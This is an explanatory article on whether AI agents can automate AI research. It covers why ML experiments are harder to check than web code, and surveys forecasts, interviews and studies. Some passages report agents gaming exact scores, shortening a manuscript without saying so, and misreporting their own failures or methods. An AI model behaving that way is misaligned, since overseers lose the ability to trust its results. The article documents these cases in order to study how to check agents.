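# How far software engineering agents will automate research and development, and why experts disagree about it

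## What would it mean for software agents to automate research and development?

A software engineering agent is an AI system that writes, runs and repairs code over many steps with little human input. AI research and development (AI research for short) is the scientific and engineering work that produces better AI systems, and a large part of it is writing code. The leading AI companies want agents to take over as much of this work as possible. Forecasters are watching because progress in the field might become very fast once AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Well-informed people disagree widely about how much of the work agents will take over, and by when.

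*AI in 2030*, a September 2025 forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research institute Epoch AI, considers a future in which human engineers oversee teams of virtual ones. A footnote adds that if agents remain unreliable, such teams may be especially hard to use in research, where "results often are less easily checkable than, for example, web development". This is one reason experts disagree about how soon, compared with other areas, the change will reach software engineering for ML experiments (runs that train or test a machine learning model to answer a question).

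That argument depends on checkability and reliability. Checkability is how easily and surely someone can tell whether a piece of work is right. Reliability is the share of attempts at a kind of task that an agent gets right. Poor checkability matters only as long as reliability is also poor, since nobody needs to check an agent that never makes mistakes. The footnote treats research code as an exception within software, one Epoch AI was less sure about. Elsewhere in the same forecast, the institute gives software engineering as a whole its best mark for reliability, because it thinks people can check code quickly relative to the time it saves and mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

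### What an agent does

Suppose a shop's web page adds the delivery charge twice whenever a customer changes the address. A developer describes the fault to an agent in a sentence or two. The agent is built around a large language model, which produces text. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes agents as systems that use such a model for reasoning and add features such as a working memory or tools. This agent's tools are a file search, an editor and a way to run programs.

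The model produces a command, say a search for "delivery" across the project's files. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to the text the model uses to produce its next step. The agent opens the most likely file and writes a short test that changes an address and compares the totals. The test fails, which reproduces the fault. The agent edits the function and runs the test again. The test now passes, but a different page breaks because it relied on the old behaviour, so the agent repairs that page and reruns every test in the project. Then it hands over the changed lines with a summary. The developer takes about a minute to open the shop, change an address and look at the total.

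Current agents can do much more than this. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) graded agents on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, November 2026) reported that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, above the earlier trend. Forecasts from 2024 and 2025 are therefore evidence of what people expected of weaker systems.

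### One experiment, from idea to result

Many research tasks resemble the repair of the shop page, but others are quite different, and an experiment on attention involves both kinds. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token (roughly, a word) to the tokens before it. In the ordinary version, the model compares every token with every earlier one, so a text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 comparisons, or 5 billion for 100,000 tokens. A "sparse" version compares each token with a limited selection of earlier ones. With 2,000 per token, the same text needs about 200 million comparisons, 25 times fewer. The experiment tests whether the model performs worse with sparse attention.

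Owen reconstructed the stages of such a project from interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. The project begins with the hypothesis that most comparisons contribute little, so a model can skip them with little loss of quality. Choosing this direction is high-level planning. Six of the eight interviewees stressed its importance, although it seems to take little dedicated time. A project on an unimportant question is wasted even if the researcher does everything afterwards correctly.

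In detailed planning, the researcher turns the hypothesis into an experiment by deciding how large a model to train, which ordinary model to compare it with, how long the test documents should be, and how much loss of quality would count as failure. In research groups, a senior person often supplies the idea and a junior one works out the experiments.

Next, the researcher builds a prototype, aiming for a first version that works at all. They take an existing model's code and replace the attention component as simply as possible. As is normal, the prototype fails at first, so the researcher reproduces the error, finds its cause and changes the code. One interviewee expected about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method. So far the work resembles repairing the shop page, and an agent can proceed in the same way.

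A working prototype may still be slow. Skipping comparisons saves arithmetic, but AI chips work fastest on large, regular blocks of numbers. Computing a scattered selection of comparisons can therefore take as long as computing the full set until someone rewrites the code to suit the hardware. Owen calls this kind of work performance engineering. Unlike in prototyping, the code already works, and the goal is to improve something measurable, such as speed or memory use. The work can require knowledge that few people write down. One interviewee described reverse-engineering a chip's design to write faster code for it.

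The researcher then launches the training runs. On a small project this is hardly a separate task, and interviewees who worked at small scale barely mentioned it. On a large project, someone has to divide a limited stock of chips among competing jobs, and one interviewee told Owen about painstakingly keeping a spreadsheet to do this. Someone also has to read the logs during the runs, notice when a machine has failed and restore the training.

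Finally, the researcher interprets the results. Suppose the sparse model runs twice as fast but scores slightly worse. The hypothesis may be right, and the drop in score may be a consequence of the sparsity. The code may contain a mistake that no test caught. Or the drop may come entirely from very long documents, and a different selection of tokens would remove it. The researcher reads individual examples, guesses at a cause and devises a smaller experiment to test the guess, with its own plan, code and bugs. Owen calls this workflow recursive because an odd result or a persistent bug at any stage can start a new cycle inside the old one. Most of the interviewees also counted reading other people's work and talking to colleagues as part of the job.

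All eight interviewees described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. An agent that only wrote and debugged code could therefore take over a large part of a researcher's day, even if the researcher still chose the questions and interpreted the results. Tests of agents tend to leave out the same two steps. In one task that Owen showed his interviewees, which is nearly the experiment described here, the agent is given a model's code and trained weights and must swap in sparse attention, train the model a little further and measure its performance. Someone has already chosen the idea before the task starts, and the task ends before anyone has to decide what the result means for the next project.

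### What a forecast can be about

"Agents will automate AI research by 2030" could be a claim about a task, a worker's hours, an occupation or the pace of progress. People who agree about one of these can disagree about the others.

Forecasts about a task are the easiest to settle. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* shows how to do this by regularly testing the best agents on a person's real work tasks. Anson Ho, a researcher at the institute, did this with his own job in February 2026. According to Hong and colleagues, the agents failed every task. Ho predicted that this would change before the end of the decade. Hong and colleagues' 65% in October comes from a wider collection of tasks, so the two results do not measure eight months of progress on the same test.

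The time saved by automating a task depends on how much of the week the task takes. Writing prototypes may take days and choosing a hypothesis an afternoon, so automating the prototypes can free far more time. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that means doing the same work in about 33 hours, which raises one person's rate of output to about 1.2 times what it was.

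An occupation consists of many tasks, and economists who study automation have long held that machines take over individual tasks but rarely whole occupations. Respondents to some surveys, however, estimate when AI will be able to do every task in an occupation. This is a much stricter test, because AI doesn't meet it until it can do the hardest task. If agents could carry out the entire sparse-attention project except for interpreting the results, they still couldn't do every task of an AI researcher.

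The pace of progress matters most for the worry about runaway AI development, and it is the furthest removed from anything a benchmark measures. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, defines a tenfold speed-up as a field making in one year, with AI's help, the progress that would take ten years with current tools, and adds that this does not require full automation. Hours saved do not convert directly into pace. The scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues put most of their saved time back into research, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI output, so some of the work was now waiting at a later stage.

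### Assistance and full automation

Forecasts also differ on whether agents will assist people, making them faster at a task, or fully automate the task, removing people from it. In the sparse-attention project, an assistant might suggest the next lines of code while the researcher writes the prototype. If the task were fully automated, she would ask for a prototype and start the training run without reading the code. Economists also describe deskilling, in which a tool lets less skilled people do a task that used to need an expert.

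Most scientific use of AI still looks like assistance. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. The study covered academics using a chatbot, so the figure is a poor guide to what agents do inside AI companies, on which OpenAI has published its own usage data.

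How easily work can be checked starts to matter when agents move from assisting researchers to full automation. A researcher working alongside an assistant can correct the code as it is written, but one who delegates the task sees only the result and must either trust it or spend time checking it. Epoch AI compares this with supervising junior engineers, who occasionally need detailed help from someone more experienced. If human engineers still have to examine the code in detail, their time becomes a bottleneck that limits the overall pace, however fast the other steps become. Agents would then remain closer to extended assistants than to a team of virtual engineers.

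### A task list for AI research

Because so much depends on which tasks a forecast covers, a list of the tasks would help. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, proposes one. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US occupations and the tasks in each. Its nearest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task there is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That is broad enough to cover the entire sparse-attention project and most other work done with a computer.

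Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks. The categories are Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run", for example, has three parts, each divided into single tasks: monitoring training and test runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the systems that serve models to users dependable. The three researchers split a task when its two halves seemed likely to be automated at very different times. They divided tasks that call for "taste", such as deciding whether a training method deserves a larger trial, especially finely because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire it.

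Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A 0 means that AI adds nothing, and a 5 means that it does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the sparse-attention prototype as an illustration.

| Rating | AI's part in the task | What it would look like for the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The researcher writes every line |
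| 1 | Marginal convenience | She looks up a function with a chatbot |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything | An assistant completes lines as she types |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | An agent writes separate components; she makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises and approves | She asks for a sparse version, corrects one choice and accepts the result |
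| 5 | Does the task autonomously | The prototype goes into a training run without her |

Only a 5 on the scale means full automation. The step from 4 to 5 is large in practice, because at 4 a person still has to know enough to tell when to reject the result.

The ratings are the three researchers' own judgements as of June 2026, and they call the method quite subjective. Epoch AI notes that posts in this newsletter series do not necessarily reflect its views. The researchers hope an improved version could supply a trend to extrapolate, such as the share of tasks that AI has automated. That share would need careful interpretation, because the sixty tasks differ in how long they take and how much they matter to progress, and nobody knows which of them AI must master before research starts to accelerate itself. Some tasks may disappear. Human researchers write memos to tell colleagues what an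 experiment found, for example, but AI systems may have other ways to share results. The researchers also concede that future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all, which a list based on human work would miss.

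## Why is an ML experiment harder to check than a web page?

How checkable a piece of work is depends on how much effort a check takes, how likely the check is to miss an error, and how much damage a missed error does later. Delegating work to an agent is worthwhile only if checking it and repairing any missed errors takes less effort, on average, than doing the work oneself.

Let *W* be the cost of doing the work oneself, including one's own mistakes, and *C* the cost of checking the agent's version. The agent gets the work wrong with probability *p*, and the check misses a wrong result with probability *m*. An error costs *R* to repair if the check catches it and *L* if it doesn't. Leaving out the agent's fee, delegation pays when

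*C* + *p* × [(1 − *m*) × *R* + *m* × *L*] < *W*

Some invented but plausible figures show how much time the developer could save by having an agent repair the shop page that charged for delivery twice. She would need an hour to repair it herself, but only a minute to check the agent's repair. Suppose the agent gets such repairs wrong one time in ten and her check misses one error in twenty. An error she catches takes 20 minutes to fix, and one she misses takes two hours of refunds and apologies. Delegating then takes 1 + 0.1 × (0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 120) = 3.5 minutes on average, compared with 60.

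The prototype for the sparse-attention experiment would take a researcher two working days, or 16 hours. To check the agent's version, she has to read the code closely and run small tests, which takes four hours and still misses half of the errors. Fixing an error she catches takes another four hours. She loses 100 hours to an error she misses, because she trains models on faulty code and then plans her next project around the result. With the same error rate of one in ten, delegating takes an average of 4 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 100) = 9.2 hours. That saves her about two-fifths of the work, whereas the developer saved nearly all of it. Once the agent's error rate passes 23%, the researcher would save time by writing the prototype herself, while the developer would save time by delegating even if the agent's first attempt failed every time.

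Epoch AI also says that an agent would need to be "extremely reliable" to decide how to spend large amounts of compute (time on AI chips) on ML experiments. It is more optimistic about lower-stakes work, such as building and debugging a web page. Owen likewise rates debugging as easier to verify than analyzing results.

### Code that runs and computes the wrong thing

The double delivery charge was visible on the screen, but many errors in ML code have no such symptom. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, define a silent bug as one that causes wrong behaviour without a crash, a hang or an error message. They reviewed 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. In one report, a user had trained a tiny model to 100% accuracy, saved it, loaded it again immediately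 and measured 50%, the same as before training. The library had changed the model's weights on reloading, and the user found out only by measuring the accuracy again. The 77 cases can't show how common silent bugs are, because people don't report bugs they haven't noticed.

Such errors also occur in the largest projects. In 2022 Hugging Face trained a language model called BLOOM-176B on 384 chips for three and a half months. Each chip held a copy of certain small layers, and the copies were supposed to stay identical. A bug in a library limited the size of weight updates on the first chip's copy only, so the copies drifted apart. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues report in *Training with Confidence* (2025) that neither accuracy nor loss (the measure of error that training reduces) looked abnormal. The engineers noticed the bug after ten days, while investigating a different problem, and needed nine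 more to merge the copies and limit the damage. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised the loss on test text by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. In the sparse-attention project, a similar drop in quality would look like evidence against sparse attention.

Reading the agent's code more carefully would catch some errors, but a wrong result can also come from software or hardware the agent didn't write. Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, and only 32% of the causes were in the user's own code. Another 32% were in the training framework, and most of the rest were in mathematical routines, hardware or compilers. The sample probably overstates the share outside user code, because 70 of the 88 cases came from GitHub issue pages, where people report faults in shared libraries.

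Agents have a further problem with silent errors, because debugging relies on error messages. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, removed functions from the code of four published ML papers and asked agents to rewrite them and reproduce the results. The first attempt crashed 69% of the time. Debugging produced working code in 29.1% of runs but correct code in only 18.6%, so more than a third of the repaired programs gave the wrong answer. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. Current ones would surely do better, but error messages still can't lead them to errors that don't produce any.

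Better tools can make errors less likely to go unnoticed. TrainCheck, built by Jiang and colleagues, infers rules from correct training programs, such as "these copies should stay identical", and checks new runs for violations. It caught 18 of 20 reproduced silent errors within a single training step. Current methods caught two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). *TTrace* (2025) describes a checker that found all 11 known silent bugs its developers tested it on in two libraries for large-scale training, plus three new ones that the chip maker NVIDIA confirmed. Some checks need very little compute because they run before training. *torchtest2* (2026) offers a set of these and describes an older tool that tests whether an untrained model's loss has the expected value and whether the model can fit a single batch of examples.

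All of these tools look for violations of general rules. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) concludes that no universal test can reliably catch every silent bug even in the libraries, because different kinds of bug need different comparisons. New research code is even harder to check, because a sparse-attention component that picks the wrong 2,000 tokens could still satisfy every rule that holds for all correct training programs.

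### The same code with different scores

The developer gets the same total when she reruns her test on the shop page, but a researcher who trains the same model twice usually gets two different scores, because training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained language models to reason in Greek, and for several weeks they treated small differences in accuracy as evidence about their training data. They built five more datasets to fix what looked like a data problem. Then they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured, so five conclusions they had already written down no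 longer held.

Their case seems to be typical. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021) measured the variation on five ML tasks and found it about as large as the usual gap between one published record and the next. They then simulated a researcher who runs each of two methods once and accepts the new one if it wins by a typical published margin. When the new method was no better, the researcher still accepted it about 10% of the time. The researcher also missed about 75% of the improvements that were real and large enough to matter.

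The remedy is to repeat the runs and compare averages, and basic statistics gives the number needed. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score between runs and Δ the true gain. With *n* runs per arm (that is, for each version under comparison), the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*n*). Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gain. The gain then has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 of these standard deviations. Solving Δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/*n*) for *n* gives

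*n* ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

If the gain is as large as the standard deviation, each arm needs 16 runs. If it is half as large, each arm needs 63 (using the more exact multiplier of 15.7), or 126 training runs for one comparison. To get the 90% chance of detection they wanted, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs per arm for their largest effect and about 40 for an effect half that size. They didn't have the resources for either.

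One run is enough to show a large effect. The original model never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts, and the retrained one did so almost always, whatever the seed. But much published ML research reports gains of a few per cent, and one run isn't enough to confirm those.

Noise does more harm when an agent tries many ideas and keeps the best, because the best score is often the luckiest. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied this in *AIRA2*, using agents that enter contests from Kaggle, a site that hosts ML competitions. Earlier agents had done worse the longer they searched. The team traced this decline mostly to unreliable scoring, though researchers had blamed overfitting, in which a solution fits the data used to select it and fails on new data. The agents had been marking their own work on changing samples of the data, so solutions tested on lucky samples won.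 Sometimes a bug in the scoring code reported a perfect result, which no later solution could beat. With self-marking, the agents' average position stayed around the 57th percentile of human entrants between 24 and 72 hours of searching. When a separate program marked every solution on the same hidden data, the average rose from the 72nd to the 76th percentile over the same period.

### Paying before the answer appears

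The tests on the shop page finish in seconds, but an ML experiment produces no result until someone has paid for training. This makes checks expensive, and errors can waste money before anyone sees them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that on heavy tasks, an agent running one experiment at a time on one chip tries roughly 1 to 20 candidate solutions a day. Jiang and colleagues note that in large training jobs, a silent error can take hours or days to show up in the loss.

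Careful comparisons take even more computing. Each ML method has settings that someone must tune, and the fairest way to compare methods is to retune them for every repetition. When Bouthillier and colleagues did this for 100 repetitions, it took 1,070 hours. Tuning once and reusing the settings took 21 hours. That gave a less accurate estimate, but varying every other source of randomness recovered much of the accuracy.

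Researchers therefore shrink their experiments, and for some questions this works well. Kim and colleagues shortened the training runs in their benchmark to save time, then compared the results with those from full-length runs on 92 attempts. About 96% of the attempts that passed the short test also passed the full one, and the short test correctly identified about 95% of the attempts that passed the full test. But their benchmark tested whether an agent had correctly rewritten existing code. A short run can mislead when researchers want to know whether a new idea will help a much larger model.

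### Small results that fail at large scale

An optimizer is the rule by which training adjusts a model's weights, and researchers regularly announce new ones that train models faster than the standard choice, AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers under equal conditions. Most of the claimed speed-ups disappeared once AdamW had properly tuned settings. The ranking of the optimizers also often changed during training, so a researcher who stopped early could have picked the wrong one. The remaining gains shrank as models grew. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) puts the advantage at about 1.4 times for models with 100 million parameters and 1.1 times for those with 1.2 billion, and notes that its own simplified theory would have predicted the advantage to grow with model size.

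A good idea can fail at scale for reasons unrelated to the idea. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method that starts training from smaller random weights. The method lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. A team that saw only the second result would reasonably have dropped the method. The gain had shrunk because of two other features of the model, a normalisation step and a tendency to concentrate attention on the first token. It returned once neither feature interfered.

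Even when small experiments predict large ones well on average, the prediction for a single decision can be poor. *DataDecide* (2025) tested how well small models predict which training data suits a larger one, using 25 datasets, 14 model sizes and ten benchmarks. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) re-examined these results to see what the agreement guarantees. Scores from models with 530 million parameters had a correlation of 0.977 with scores from models with a billion. A team that knew only this figure could not have ruled out the worst available choice of data, which would have lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. A more informative statistic reduced the maximum possible loss to just over five points. These are worst-case limits, and most teams would lose much less. A web page that works for one visitor may also fail for 100,000, but developers can simulate those visitors cheaply.

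### No right answer to compare with

The developer can check the shop's total because it should equal the price of the goods plus one delivery charge. The researcher is running her experiment because nobody knows what the sparse-attention model should score. She can compare the result only with what she expected, which is a poor check because an experiment is most valuable when the expectation is wrong.

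A replication can be checked against the published number, but that number is not always reliable. *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, a 2024 article in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, reports that experts in the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge failed to reproduce more than a third of the papers, even with the code and data. If an agent's number differs from the published one, the mistake may therefore be in the paper. Kim and colleagues dealt with this by using only papers that other people had already replicated and by rerunning the original code first. That takes human time for every paper, and it cannot be done for an experiment nobody has run before.

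### What a failed experiment means

When a test fails on the shop page, the developer concludes that the code is wrong, because she knows that charging for delivery once is possible. When an ML experiment shows no gain, the idea or the code may be bad, and the result looks the same either way.

Suppose 30% of the ideas a research group tries are good. A correct test shows a gain 90% of the time if the idea is good and 5% of the time if it isn't. If the agent implements the idea wrongly, the test shows a gain 5% of the time whether or not the idea is good. Out of 1,000 ideas, 300 are good and 700 are not. However well the agent works, 665 of the 700 bad ideas show no gain, so its mistakes affect only how many of the good ideas also show no gain.

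| Agent implements the idea correctly | Good ideas that show no gain (of 300) | Bad ideas that show no gain (of 700) | Chance that an idea is good after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 30 | 665 | 4% |
| 80% of the time | 81 | 665 | 11% |
| 50% of the time | 158 | 665 | 19% |

In the middle row, a good idea shows no gain with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.27, so 81 of the 300 good ideas show no gain. So do 665 bad ideas, which means an idea with a negative result has an 81 / (81 + 665) = 11% chance of being good. A negative result from a perfect agent leaves little chance that the idea is good, but one from an agent that is right half the time only lowers the chance from 30% to 19%. A group that used the less reliable agent and dropped every idea with a negative result would throw away more than half of its good ideas.

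Positive results are more reliable. When a test shows a gain, the idea is good 89% of the time if the agent is perfect and 80% of the time if the agent is right half the time. This assumes that botched tests rarely show a gain, which the scoring bugs at Meta put in doubt. If botched tests showed a gain 30% of the time, a positive result from the agent in the middle row would mean a good idea 77% of the time instead of 86%.

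Agents do misread failures in this way. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to doing research with AI, warns that agents often respond to a crash by declaring that the approach "doesn't work" and moving on. After its code ran out of memory, one agent concluded that the method didn't scale. It later found that the code was building a large matrix it didn't need. Without the matrix, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists the same mistake, along with code that differs fundamentally from the method the agent said it would use. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover known findings, adds two failures that can occur even when the code is correct: running too few examples to see a pattern, and drawing the wrong conclusion from a sound experiment.

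A researcher can separate bad code from a bad idea with a positive control, a case where she already knows that a gain should appear. If the code shows no gain there either, the code is at fault. If these controls expose four in five botched implementations and the agent repairs them, its share of correct implementations rises from 80% to 96%, and the chance that an idea with a negative result is actually good falls from 11% to 6%.

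*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes the checks used in a project where AI agents wrote and ran much of the code. The researchers fixed each experiment's plan in advance, tested every analysis script on positive and negative controls before using it on the results, and had a program compare every reported number with the original logs. The checks caught two errors: a statistic that counted a game player's decisions when the player had no ammunition, and a draft in which an agent had shortened the manuscript without saying so. It is unknown how many errors the checks missed.

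### Research that is easy to check and web work that isn't

The difference between web pages and ML experiments is only a rough guide, because some web work is hard to check and some ML work is easy to check. For example, a kernel is a small program that carries out one mathematical operation on a chip. To check a faster kernel, an engineer runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, compares the outputs and times both. It is almost as easy to check whether a model reaches a fixed loss with less training, although results still vary randomly between runs.

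Web work also has parts that nobody can check by looking at the page. A login form may work perfectly and still let an attacker read other customers' orders. Testing for that means searching for attacks nobody has thought of yet, and finding none may only mean that the search was too short. Whether code is easy to maintain becomes clear months later, when someone tries to change it. Agents' code can pass every test and still be unfit to merge into a project.

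| Task | Cost of a check | Chance that it misses an error | Cost of a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the shop's delivery charge | A minute | Low | A few refunds |
| Protect the shop's customer data | Days of expert testing | High | A data breach |
| Make a kernel faster | Minutes of chip time | Low with varied inputs | Wrong results in every model that uses it |
| Find out whether sparse attention harms quality | Many training runs | High | Later projects built on a false result |

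Research with an exact score still needs judgement, because an agent can raise the score without doing the work. *Infinity Machine* (2026) records four incidents in which agents gamed exact scores on research problems. In two of them, the agents described the exploit in their reports before the operator found it in the scores. One final message listed the loophole under "review risk". Reading the reports was an easy check, but it would have caught only half of the incidents. Other agents in the same project reported faults in the operator's software that they could have exploited.

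So Epoch AI's footnote holds for experiments meant to answer an open question, but much less for research engineering with a measurable target. By the same reasoning, agents should take over kernel work well before they take over securing payment pages.

### Why checkable work is easier to train on

How easily a task can be checked also affects how good agents become at it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. When a program can do the scoring, as tests do for code and proof checkers do for mathematics, developers can run enormous numbers of attempts without paying people to mark them.

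The three quantities that matter for delegation also matter for training. Testing a million repairs like the one to the shop page, at ten seconds each, takes about 2,800 hours of ordinary computing. Running a million experiments that each occupy a chip for eight hours takes eight million chip-hours. Noise weakens the training signal, since a lucky seed earns the same reward as a better method. A scorer that misses errors does more damage, because training then reinforces those errors. Writing about agents in general, Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that software engineering and mathematics offer rapid feedback that a program can verify, whereas research involves "noisy evaluation signals".

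Forecasts of automated research depend heavily on how far such training carries over to work that is hard to check. There is reason to expect some carry-over, because an agent that learns to write correct code for problems with known answers can use the same skill in an experiment whose answer is unknown. Developers can also turn research into scored exercises, as Kim and colleagues did by hiding parts of published code whose results they knew. But these exercises always have a right answer, so they give an agent little practice in deciding whether to believe a surprising result.

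Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested what the training changes in a small, controlled experiment. After their first round of training, 24% of the model's answers lacked the requested format. Reinforcement learning with scores from a program cut this to 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards had no such effect. The rate at which the model followed an instruction to think in English rose by 9.1 percentage points, short of the target they had set in advance. The rate at which it reasoned in Greek, which the reward did not measure, stayed at 98%. The model improved most clearly on what the program could score. This is weak evidence about the larger question, because formatting an answer is very different from exercising research judgement.

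Evidence from stronger models is more encouraging but harder to interpret. The agents that Hong and colleagues graded did fairly well on a set of tasks that included planning research projects, which has no exact score. But newer models also differ from older ones in size, training data and the amount of human feedback used in training, so we can't credit this result to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks alone.

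ML experiments would be much easier to check if agents could check their own, but the 2025 evidence suggested they did this poorly. Kim and colleagues let GPT-4o attempt each of their tasks five times. A single attempt succeeded 35% of the time, and at least one of the five succeeded 48% of the time, so a perfect checker would have added 13 percentage points. When the model chose which attempt to submit, it gained only part of that, because it often failed to recognise a correct experiment it had produced.

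## What did AI researchers predict about their own work?

In 2024 Owen, a member of Epoch AI's staff, asked the eight researchers he interviewed which parts of their work AI would automate over the next five years. Four of them brought up reliability, and all four said that someone would have to inspect an unreliable agent's work, which could cancel the benefit if it took long enough. *AI in 2030*, which Epoch AI published a year later, makes the same argument. One researcher complained that AI-written code already caused errors that took time to debug. This researcher said that a human engineer could at least explain the purpose of each part, whereas an AI's explanations were weaker and had less to do with any original intention.

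The eight agreed on much of this and still expected very different things by 2029.

### Optimists, pessimists and the four in between

Owen looked for people who had published at leading ML conferences or had similar experience, and found them through their papers, professional contacts and referrals. Three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Each interview lasted an hour and covered a fixed set of topics, but Owen could follow up on the answers. The researchers described a typical day, predicted which tasks AI would take over, and explained why. Then he showed them two tests for AI agents and asked how much of their time an agent would save if it could do such tasks.

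Two of the eight researchers expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a description in ordinary language. One pictured people talking to a huge model that managed the code, ran the experiments and perhaps looked after the next big training run. Four expected AI assistants to keep improving but to automate few tasks fully. The remaining two thought AI would help with easier programming but do little for research. One of them put the gain from an assistant at 20 to 50% at most, and called even that "pretty optimistic". Most of the eight stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions.

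All eight researchers agreed, however, that automation before 2029 would concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, and not on creating hypotheses or analysing results. Owen used their answers to sort the stages of a project by how easily AI could automate them. He classed building prototypes, debugging and monitoring training runs as easier, and choosing a research direction and analysing results as harder. He classed detailed planning, performance engineering and organising large training runs as unclear.

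### What stood in the way

The researchers named five weaknesses that AI would have to overcome. Some who named a weakness also expected it to shrink substantially within five years.

| Weakness | Raised by | Of these, expected substantial improvement | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | An agent reports that a new method failed, and the fault may be in its own code |
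| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 | Raising a model's score from 75% to 80% by whatever means the agent can find |
| Long-context reasoning | 3 | 1 | Making real use of a whole code base, as opposed to fitting it into the model's input |
| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 | Designing an abstraction that suits both the researcher and the chip |
| Novelty | 2 | 0 | Inventing training methods that work only at very large scale |

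As the third column shows, half of the researchers who worried about reliability thought that AI would become much more reliable by 2029, while nobody who raised deep reasoning or novelty predicted a similar improvement in those. The numbers are tiny, but if these researchers are right, the effort of checking an agent's code will be a temporary obstacle, whereas the lack of deep reasoning and novelty will last longer.

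Three researchers mentioned compute as a practical obstacle that could remain even if agents became capable enough. Running agents takes chips, especially if the agents run their own experiments, and a lab might prefer to use its spare chips for experiments that people have planned.

Two others said that researchers need to know their own code in detail. Writing a new method by hand requires many small decisions, and remembering them helps when a strange result turns up weeks later. Even an agent that never made a mistake would leave the researcher knowing less about her own experiment, and she would have to read the code before she could interpret the outcome.

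### The same test, 60% of the job or a few days of it

Owen's first test was the sparse-attention task. In the second, the agent had to find and fix a bug in code that uses CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its chips. A CUDA program can put operations into several queues, called streams, which the chip works through at the same time. The bug was of the sort that occurs when an operation in one stream reads numbers before another stream has finished writing them, which makes the result wrong.

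Five of the eight thought an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments like the first would speed up AI research significantly, and three doubted it. Six thought the same of an agent that could debug, and two doubted it. Their estimates of the time saved varied widely. One researcher, who had spent at least a month implementing different kinds of sparse attention, said such an agent would automate 60% of the job. Another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

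Taken literally, these answers imply very different increases in one person's output. Someone who hands over 60% of her hours could do the same work in 40% of the time, and so produce 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as much. Someone who saves three days in a project of 60 working days could produce about 1.05 times as much. Much of this gap comes from differences between their jobs, since one of them implemented attention variants for a living and the other considered that code simple.

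Checking could also account for a large gap. The figure of 2.5 assumes that the agent's work takes none of the researcher's time. In the invented sparse-attention example, delegating the prototype saved only 42.5% of the time after checks and repairs. If the same proportion applied to the whole 60%, the agent would save 25.5% of the researcher's time and raise her output by about 34%, to 1.34 times its original level. That gain is within the 20 to 50% range that the pessimist called a ceiling, so two people who expect the same agent could give an optimist's and a pessimist's answer if they disagree only about how much checking it needs.

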